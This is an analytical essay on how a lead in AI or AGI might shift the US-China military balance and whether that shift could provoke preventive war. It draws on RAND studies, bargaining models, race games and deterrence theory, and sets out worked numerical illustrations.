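In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that draws on his RAND paper with Joel Predd, Mitre (2025) describes two ways AGI might change the military balance. A "wonder weapon" would appear suddenly and give its first owner a decisive advantage. A systemic shift would change what armed forces need to be good at, for example by making it easier to hide or by making numbers more useful than precision. The countries that adapted best would benefit from such a shift, whether or not they led in AI.

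### Cyber operations

Mitre's main example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. He asks what the US government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. A country could use such a system without building ships or recruiting soldiers, so this is the clearest way an AI lead might produce military dominance without a larger economy.

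Fearon thinks a country could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a short time, if it could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors. He does not know whether this is realistic. The damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary, so an attacker who wanted to take territory or destroy weapons would still need forces close enough to do it before the victim recovered.

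Defenders can also make such an attack less likely to succeed by disconnecting their most important systems from outside networks (air-gapping) and keeping backup means of communication. If they have good AI of their own, they can use it to find flaws before the attacker does. In the tests described earlier, Chinese open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models from four to seven months before, so the leader would not have long to act.

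If both sides have these skills, neither can be sure its own equipment will work in a war. When something fails, it may be hard to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could discourage attacks slightly, because complicated operations would become riskier.

### Drones and numbers

AI could also replace pilots and operators, letting a country use many more weapons than it has trained people to control. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) examines how AI affects several military contests, including the one between quantity and quality. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones.

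The calculation uses a model from the First World War. In the version by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, if every unit can fire at any enemy unit, then

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)².

An extra drone both adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy another target, so a follower can offset a large gap in quality with a much smaller advantage in numbers.

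| Leader's advantage in quality per drone | Follower's numerical advantage that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times |

The formula favours numbers less when units can fight only one opponent at a time. Strength is then quality multiplied by number, so it takes ten times as many drones to offset a tenfold advantage in quality. The formula also assumes that both sides can find each other. If AI let a smaller force see a larger one first, the smaller force might win the battle before the larger one could fire.

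The leader can have both quality and numbers by putting its better software in cheap drones, but only if its factories can build as many as the follower's. China's manufacturing industry is larger than America's, so the American lead in AI might only make up for that difference. Burdette suggests that the US military look for ways to combine AI with large numbers of weapons, deception, decisions by local commanders, and networks that can survive cyberattacks. That would be a considerable change for armed forces that rely on small numbers of very expensive weapons.

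Better targeting could have a more immediate effect. Fearon says that if China were first to get AI that improves targeting, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could make this harder by dispersing and moving its missiles. Once more than one state has such AI, he guesses that it would help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors would expose them. The stakes he describes are smaller pieces of territory, which AI might help a country win without letting it conquer a nuclear power.

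### Intelligence and planning

NSI's summary of a later talk by Mitre, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), lists another possible wonder weapon, tools that accurately predict the outcomes of complex situations. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues explain how even a small lead in such tools might have a large effect.

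One factor is how many successive decisions an AI system can think through reliably. Some military traps look like opportunities at first and turn out to be mistakes several decisions later. If a trap takes eight decisions to close, a side that can plan nine decisions ahead can use it against a side that can plan only seven, but the trap stops working once the weaker side can plan eight. A gap that seems minor in average test scores could therefore be decisive for some operations and irrelevant for others.

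This reasoning fits chess better than war. If a planner predicts the result of each decision correctly 90% of the time, it predicts eight in a row correctly only 43% of the time. Fearon adds that a general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no computer could predict the result. Very little data exists for testing forecasts of great-power war, so a government would also struggle to tell a planning system that makes excellent forecasts from one that makes confident but wrong ones.

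AI may give a military a practical advantage in planning well before anyone can predict a war. Moving fuel, scheduling repairs and sorting satellite pictures are frequent tasks whose results people can check. Better AI should make existing forces more effective at these tasks without a larger economy, but the improvement would probably be more like that from good staff work than from a decisive new weapon.

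### Faster weapons research

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in detecting submarines ten times as fast, so that ten years of research achieve what would otherwise take a century. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last of the twelve first went on patrol, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected by the time that submarine retired.

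If research ran ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal 70 months of ordinary research, which is longer than the US nuclear monopoly lasted. This is the best argument that such a short lead could matter in power transition theories, which describe shifts over decades.

But research involves more than thinking, since engineers also have to build sensors and test them at sea. If thinking takes up half of a project's time and AI makes only that half ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before. The seven-month lead then equals about 13 months of ordinary research. Others can also make the same discovery independently. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret, but academics invented it independently years later. A follower with AI seven months behind could likewise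 rediscover much of what the leader knew.

There are few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by letting researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues, who work at an AI company, lean towards acceleration but say nobody can yet project its size.

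Private companies pay for most AI development, so a government could develop new weapons faster without enlarging its military research budget. But the companies' spending is still part of the economy, and a poor country that wanted to lead in AI research would have to find the money for the computers.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A state has a secure second strike if it could suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines as a central part of that ability because submarines are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues note that AI might help scientists discover materials that remain superconducting at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors more practical at sea. No such breakthrough had been confirmed by February 2026.

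Fearon accepts that AI could make some nuclear forces easier to find. But he doubts that it could make a disarming attack reliable, because the attacker would have to deal with submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. The table gives the chance that no launcher survives, assuming for simplicity that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 50 launchers | 100 launchers | 300 launchers |
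|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

Even in the last row, an attacker facing 100 launchers runs a one-in-ten risk that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry a dozen or more missiles. Real attacks would not succeed or fail independently, because a new sensor might expose every submarine at once or a single software error might let them all survive. The attacker could not rehearse the operation, so it would not know which row of the table applied.

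Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who has studied AI and nuclear war and argues that combining readings from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

A perfect defence against missiles looks even less likely, because missiles can change course and a defender has to tell warheads from decoys. An enemy could also turn to weapons that do not fly. American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Cyberattacks on a rival's command systems might delay retaliation, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. States can also protect their command systems by isolating them more carefully than they do now.

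His conclusion seems right for a large, well-protected arsenal, but less so for a small one or for a country with little time to respond. Russia announced Poseidon in 2018, 16 years after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. If AI produced a way to track submarines within two years, a response that slow would come far too late. Some countermeasures would be quicker, such as adding decoys, keeping more bombers in the air, or, as Fearon mentions, putting missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy vessels could not follow them.

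AI could also make a first strike somewhat less dangerous for the attacker without making it safe. Fearon thinks a planned attack would still be unlikely, and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Kugler and Zagare would have to take this smaller advantage more seriously, because on their account it might change a leader's choice, as the fall from 900 to 800 did in the earlier example.

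The debate has partly moved from whether AI will give someone a decisive advantage to how a country could survive if a rival gained one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare ways to counter a rival's new military capabilities. They see danger in the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. Their advice is attractive because it doesn't require a confident forecast, but it assumes the defender will have enough time to find a counter.

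### Why military use comes later

A laboratory's lead is of no use to an army until someone has bought the system, fitted it to weapons, trained people and changed how units work. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* studied why some armed forces adopt innovations faster than others. Mitre concludes from the history of military innovation that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. In a recent example, drones that Azerbaijan had bought mainly from Turkey and Israel helped it defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020.

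Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the idea of a general-purpose technology to armed forces. They expect such a technology to affect many military activities, to take a long time to do so, and to help partly by making a country's industry more productive. Their main case is electricity, which played a notable part in the First World War, more than forty years after the dynamo of 1871. Its military uses kept spreading between the wars, by which time they included radio for coordinating fleets, searchlights, submarine propulsion and systems for aiming guns.

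Russia's case shows that being first with one military use of electricity is not enough. Its forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but they lacked a strong electrical industry to draw on. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a strong civilian industry in a new technology helps an army with all of that technology's applications, and that laggards will not necessarily catch up.

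On this point they disagree with Horowitz and Daniel Drezner, who have suggested that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and so narrow military gaps. Both views could be partly right, because a rival may obtain a model within months but remain far behind in the engineers, data centres and suppliers needed to use it well. This is fairly good news for the United States, which has the strongest AI industry, but its armed forces still have to use what that industry makes.

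Several people who know the US military doubt that it will assimilate AI quickly. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says the Defense Department doesn't need a wake-up call; it needs "to get out of bed".

A small difference in adoption speed can outweigh the whole AI lead. If the United States takes five years to put a new system into service, and China obtains equally good AI seven months later but takes only four years, China has the working system five months sooner.

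In a crisis, the computing power a government can use depends on how quickly it can turn civilian data centres to national purposes. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long this would take. If the United States has five times as much computing power as China but can redirect only 10% of it in the first month, while China can redirect half, the two governments have equal amounts to use that month.

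AI may spread through armed forces faster than electricity did, because an army can install better software on drones it already owns, while electricity required new power stations. War also speeds up adoption, as the rapid development of drones in Ukraine has shown. The forty years electricity took are therefore a better guide to changes that require new weapons and a different kind of army than to software updates.

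### Which routes bypass GDP

How far an AI lead can make up for a smaller economy depends on how much the leader has to build. Cyber operations and better planning require the least building, once a country has the computers and people to use them. In these areas, a lead of some months could give a smaller economy with excellent AI an advantage over a larger one. But rivals can also improve their software quickly, so the advantage is unlikely to last.

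Large fleets of drones require factories and spare parts, so industry, and therefore much of GDP, still matters. Faster research can produce the design for a new weapon without a larger economy, but not thousands of copies of it. A disarming nuclear strike would upset the balance most, because it would remove the protection that lets a smaller state resist a larger one. It is also the least likely of these routes to work, and tracking an entire nuclear arsenal would require a lot of hardware as well as good AI.

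An AI lead is more likely to decide a short war than a long one. If an AI system blinded an enemy's sensors for three weeks, that could decide a one-month fight over an island. In a four-year war like those power transition theory is about, the enemy would have time to repair its sensors, copy the system and build new weapons, and the size of the two economies would matter much more.

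## Would an AI lead set off the conflict the theories predict?

The theories disagree about whose AI lead is dangerous. In Organski's theory, a lead held by the dominant state adds to its preponderance and makes war less likely, while a lead held by a dissatisfied challenger brings it closer to overtaking the dominant state. In theories of preventive war such as Copeland's, any large expected shift in power threatens peace, because the side about to fall behind may attack before it does.

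| | United States pulls ahead | China pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Organski | War less likely | War more likely if China is dissatisfied |
| Preventive war | China may attack first | The United States may attack first |

Even the prediction from Organski's theory depends on how output is measured. At market exchange rates, China is still below the parity band, so an American gain from AI would keep it there for longer. At purchasing power parity, China's output is already about 136% of America's. If AI raised American output by 13% relative to China's, the ratio would fall to 120% and the two countries would be back in the band. The United States would need a relative gain of 70% to push China below the band. Under the theory, a moderate American gain from AI would therefore make war more likely by this measure, and only a huge gain would make it less likely.

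### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't guarantee that it will keep to them once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail in this way even when neither side misjudges the other.

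An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Two states are dividing something worth 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p but would lose c by fighting, so war is worth p − c to it. Later, its chance of winning will drop by s. It gives weight d to the time after that drop and 1 − d to the time before it.

The best the rising side can do is give up the whole stake until the shift. After that, it will offer only what the declining side could get by fighting, which can't be less than zero. The declining side therefore fights if

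p − c > (1 − d) + d × (the larger of 0 and p − s − c).

With p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and d = 0.8, war is worth 0.3, and the declining side fights if s is greater than 0.175, that is, if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to below 32.5%.

Changing either d or c can prevent the war. If the shift is further away, so that d is 0.5, even the largest shift doesn't lead to war, because the rising side has enough time to make the concessions that keep the peace. The largest shift also doesn't lead to war if fighting would bring greater losses, so that c is 0.4.

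If leaders discount the future by 5% a year, a weight of 0.8 means the shift is a little over four years away, and 0.5 means about thirteen and a half years. With the original values of p and c, a shift more than seven years away never brings war. The pace of the shift also matters. A shift of 0.3 that comes all at once brings war, but the same shift in six steps of 0.05, spaced a little over four years apart, does not. Organski's transitions take decades, which gives the two sides time to keep adjusting their bargain. They might not have that time if AI changed the balance in a year.

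The example pessimistically assumes that the rising side takes everything it can after the shift. If its later offers also let the declining side keep the 0.2 that it saves by not fighting, war requires a shift of more than 0.375, about twice as large as before. A state that expects decent treatment from a stronger rival can therefore tolerate a much bigger loss of power without going to war.

### Speed and secrecy

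The historical evidence that fast shifts are more dangerous is weaker than this reasoning suggests. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Woosang Kim and James Morrow modeled the two sides' choices and tested the model on the great powers. They found no clear relationship between the speed of a shift and war. The rising state's dissatisfaction, the two sides' attitudes to risk, and the losses expected from fighting mattered more.

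That result is a reason for caution about claims that speed alone brings war. But the shifts studied came mostly from industrial growth, so they were all slow compared with what some people expect from AI. Even if it makes little difference whether a shift takes ten years or thirty, a shift within one year could still have a large effect.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), point out that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from a state's decision to invest in weapons, not from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, and the threat deters the state from investing. If they can't see it, the state may be tempted to present them with a finished weapon. Rivals who know this may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the suspected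 weapons programme turned out not to exist.

For instance, suppose a state would lose 0.5 if its rival secretly completed a weapon, and would lose 0.1 by attacking. If an attack always works, the state should attack whenever it thinks the secret programme is more than 20% likely to exist. If an attack works only half the time, that threshold rises to 40%. A state with more effective means of attack is therefore more likely to attack a rival that has no secret programme.

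Satellites can detect data centres and power stations, but not an unreleased model or a better training method. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side could therefore go to war expecting to win. One side might also have lost control of important systems to a cyberattack without knowing it.

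A leader that hides its best models protects them from copying, but by Debs and Monteiro's argument it also gives its rival more reason to suspect a serious threat. Publishing more would reassure the rival but also help it catch up.

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about what this means for the pace of AI development. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI arrives when states can't judge each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, but racing gives both sides good reasons for secrecy. A fast, secret race would combine uncertainty about capabilities with neglect of safety and security.

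### Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

RAND's Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
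- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands from it once it is stronger.

The first corresponds roughly to s and d in the illustration, the second to p, and the third to c. The fourth corresponds to the assumption that the rising side will later take all it can. According to the framework, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

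Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

A country that already has AGI would know what the technology can do and might have better means of attack, which could explain the second conclusion even though the country without AGI has more to fear. Suppose AGI has raised the leading country's chance of winning a war to 0.8 and lowered the cost to 0.1. With d still at 0.8, it would fight to prevent any shift greater than 0.075, less than half the earlier threshold. This is a problem for Organski's assumption that a satisfied dominant state has little reason to attack, because even a satisfied state may want to stay safely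 ahead.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect much more interference. They claim that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The sabotage might range from a cyberattack to a strike on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think the threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance.

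In Debs and Monteiro's terms, this is the case in which rivals can see the investment and the threat of attack prevents it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that AI doesn't fit that case, because intelligence about a rival's progress probably wouldn't be reliable enough to justify starting a war. It is also unclear how advanced a rival's AI would have to be before a state should attack. The essay adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

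The last objection is strong against a campaign to destroy an entire industry but weaker against sabotage that only delays one project. If a laboratory was expected to reach a critical stage three months before its rivals, a four-month delay might be enough to erase its lead. The saboteur could keep the operation small and hope that nobody traced it.

Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that small operations are also the hardest to deter. An attacker that expects to remain undetected has little fear of retaliation. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not help either, because a country that is losing the race might welcome losses on both sides. But attacks small enough to hide often do less damage, so they may be the least useful.

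Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. Its leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they can, and expect to make better use of it. Sabotage would then damage the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company. If a country that is behind thinks it will catch up soon, it has little reason to start a war to stop the leader.

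Fearon, who helped make the commitment problem central to the study of war, does not think the problem justifies extreme measures over AGI. He argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear retaliation limits how much a state can lose by being second. In the illustration, this makes s small when a country's survival is at stake, though perhaps not when a disputed island is. He adds that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, as unlimited fears of it assume, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing for such power would make little sense, since people couldn't trust even their own government with it.

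Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might accept the risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, so competition over AI could also aggravate the dispute over the island, which might lead to war anyway.

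Past preventive attacks have mostly been against weaker targets. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. Iran has already bombed data centres in a war that was not about AI, hitting Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. That makes strikes on data centres easier to imagine, but bombing them in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

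### Competition without war

Governments can also respond to an expected shift without attacking anyone, by speeding up their own research. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI cautiously or quickly. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B. If either country hurries, both suffer harm, which might come from an accident, misuse or conflict between them. A cautious country facing a fast one has a chance x, less than one half, of getting AGI first.

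Hurrying is better for each country, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > shared harm.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by hurrying while its rival is cautious. Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so this gain is 12. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared harm is 10 and when it is 15. (The numbers are invented.)

| Choices | Harm of 10 | Harm of 15 |
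|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 | 70 |
| It hurries, rival is cautious | 72 | 67 |
| It is cautious, rival hurries | 48 | 43 |
| Both hurry | 60 | 55 |

When the harm is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hurrying, so both end up with 60 instead of the 70 they could have had. When the harm is 15, neither wants to be the first to hurry, so mutual caution is stable. But each will still hurry if it expects the other to, so they need some way to check on each other.

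The result depends on how much more the first country gets than the second. If rivals can copy AGI within months, B might be 90 instead of 40. The gain from hurrying then falls from 12 to 2, and mutual caution is stable even if the shared harm is only 3. Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage therefore drives both the race and the pressure for preventive war.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with repeated rounds, in each of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, the countries receive some return from ordinary AI progress. Suppose the harm is 10 and each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable when it returns at least 0.22 more per round than hurrying alone does. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 2. Cooperation therefore gets harder to sustain as governments come to think AGI is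 near.

The model covers racing but not the decision to fight, and it assumes that both countries have the same information and view of the risks. A related RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. These risks could create conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading. The leader might then share information about dangers with its rival while keeping its best methods to itself.

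### Acting on a belief about AI

None of these decisions requires an actual change in power. In the illustration, the declining side attacks because of what it expects to happen later, so an AI lead could produce the behaviour the theories predict even if the expected gain in power never came.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises on a hypothetical AGI crisis, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't bear the consequences of a war, so their advice may be bolder than a real government's. But the participants' disagreement began with different definitions of AGI and different estimates of how much time was left, and real officials would have to settle both questions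 too.

Governments may make the opposite mistake. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have never dealt with it. This would make preventive war less likely, but it could also lead governments to ignore the risk of losing control of AI. According to Clark, advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the world might help them prepare, but might also make them more willing to attack a rival.

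Leaders may also misjudge who controls the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's success as part of the American state's power. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense showed that Washington can't use a company's AI however it likes. But if Beijing thinks Washington can, it will respond accordingly.

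Governments' beliefs about AI might be more accurate than the standard measures of power. If AI were about to transform warfare, a government that waited for GDP to show it would react too late. But a real transformation and a false alarm might look the same beforehand. Public estimates of how far China lags vary widely, even for models that anyone can test. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate the abilities of models that a rival was hiding.

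### Critics of the link with war

The argument so far assumes that shifts in power cause wars. Lebow and Valentino reject that assumption, and Steve Chan, a political scientist who has written several critiques of power transition theory, also doubts that a change in ranking explains much by itself. The United States passed Britain peacefully, and the Soviet Union fought a long cold war with the United States without ever overtaking it. Chan argues that in 1914 Germany worried less about Britain than about Russia, which was still weaker but growing.

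These objections weaken Organski's theory more than the commitment-problem explanation. If Germany attacked in 1914 to stop Russia's rise, it did so before Russia had overtaken it, and a successful preventive war would have kept that from happening. A count of actual transitions can therefore miss wars caused by the fear of one. *The War Ledger* had already shown that overtaking often happens without war, so peaceful cases don't refute either theory.

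The same defence makes theories of preventive war hard to test, because one can find a frightened government before almost any war. To show that fear of decline was the cause, one needs evidence that leaders expected a particular loss and would otherwise have kept the peace. Even then, the bargaining model can explain only why a large shift makes war possible, not how often governments facing such a shift choose war.

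Chan also questions the assumption that the dominant state is content with the existing order and the challenger is not. Organski's school expects an American lead in AI to be peaceful because it assumes the United States is satisfied with that order. But a much stronger United States might want to change the order, as Gilpin's calculation suggested. China's reaction would then depend more on what Washington began to demand than on the size of the AI lead.

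### Sharing the technology, keeping it or confronting the rival

A leader that wants to keep its advantage and avoid war has to consider how each policy looks to the follower. Each row of the table changes one thing in the first illustration, in which the follower would win a war with probability 0.5 at a cost of 0.2, the future has weight 0.8, and AI is about to reduce the follower's chance of winning by 0.3.

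| What the leader does | Effect in the illustration | Does the follower fight? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole advantage | Shift of 0.3 | Yes |
| Shares enough to halve it | Shift of 0.15 | No |
| Slows the shift | Two widely spaced steps of 0.15 | No |
| Protects its data centres | Follower's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.35 | No |
| Makes misuse of the advantage seem less likely | Follower sees a 50% chance of the shift | No |

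Sharing is the most direct remedy because it reduces the loss the follower fears, and the leader can share without releasing the weights of its best model. Mueller mentions technology-sharing agreements and greater transparency as possible reassurances. The leader could also sell access, let others use its medical discoveries, or agree to limits on military use.

Organski's theory gives a reason to be careful with this remedy, since sharing with a dissatisfied challenger could bring it closer to parity without making it more satisfied. Sharing things that give the challenger a stake in the existing order would be safer than sharing things that mainly strengthen its armed forces, but the two are hard to separate with general-purpose AI.

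China already obtains part of the technology without permission, through distillation, which may also reduce Beijing's fear of being left behind permanently. American officials have good reasons to stop distillation, but stopping it completely would make the American lead more threatening. Copying is not a reliable way to keep the peace, since the United States resents it and gets nothing in return. Still, the measures that would help an AI lead last long enough to count as power could also give China more reason to act against that lead.

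If the leading country keeps the technology, it can try to show that it won't use it to threaten its rival's survival. Patell and Guest call this restraint and identify two problems with it. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, the leading country's aims might change, because a new government could take over or because power itself might alter what its leaders want.

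They compare several ways of making a promise of restraint believable:

- **Public promises** put the leader's reputation at risk, but a country that had gained overwhelming power might no longer need its reputation, and American voters might not punish a broken promise to a foreign rival.
- **Money spent now** is poor evidence of good intentions, because an aggressive leader would also spend it to avoid an attack before it was ready.
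- **Assets held in escrow** are more promising. The leader would place them under someone else's control and lose them if it broke its promise, though they would have to be worth more than what it could gain by breaking it.
- **Technical limits** could stop AI systems from helping to attack another country. Nobody yet knows how to make such limits reliable, or how to prove to a rival that no secret system lacks them.

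The follower's uncertainty makes restraint easier to demonstrate, because the follower doesn't have to be certain that it is safe. It has reason to fear for its survival only if it believes that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it to threaten the follower's survival. If the follower gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three is only 51%. In the illustration with a shift of 0.3, the follower fights only if it thinks the shift is more than 58% likely, so it would keep the peace despite being quite confident of each step.

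Mueller suggests that the leader can also make an attack less likely to succeed by hiding or hardening its facilities, spreading them out, and making them easy to replace. These measures work even if the rival doesn't believe the leader's promises, but they cost money in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Frelinger and Mueller intend this resilience to avoid disaster rather than to win the race, which seems sensible for a lead that may last only months.

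The case for confrontation is the weakest. A preventive strike on China might delay its AI companies, but they could rebuild from published methods and copies of their models, and the strike could set off a nuclear crisis between the two countries. With the cost of war at 0.4, no shift in the illustration would justify a strike. Racing to an unbeatable lead is a less violent form of confrontation. If it worked, the United States would reach the preponderance that Organski thought was safest, but the danger of preventive war would be greatest just before then, when China could see the lead coming and still had time to act.

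China can reasonably expect to narrow the lead that the United States holds in 2026, so the United States runs fairly little risk of preventive war by keeping the technology and protecting it against attack. The case for sharing would become stronger if the lead started to look permanent, but the United States would then have more to lose by sharing. It could not solve this by promising now to share later, because China could not hold it to that promise once the United States was much stronger. The two governments would have to agree on what to share, and how to enforce the agreement, while China was still strong enough to respond to a breach.
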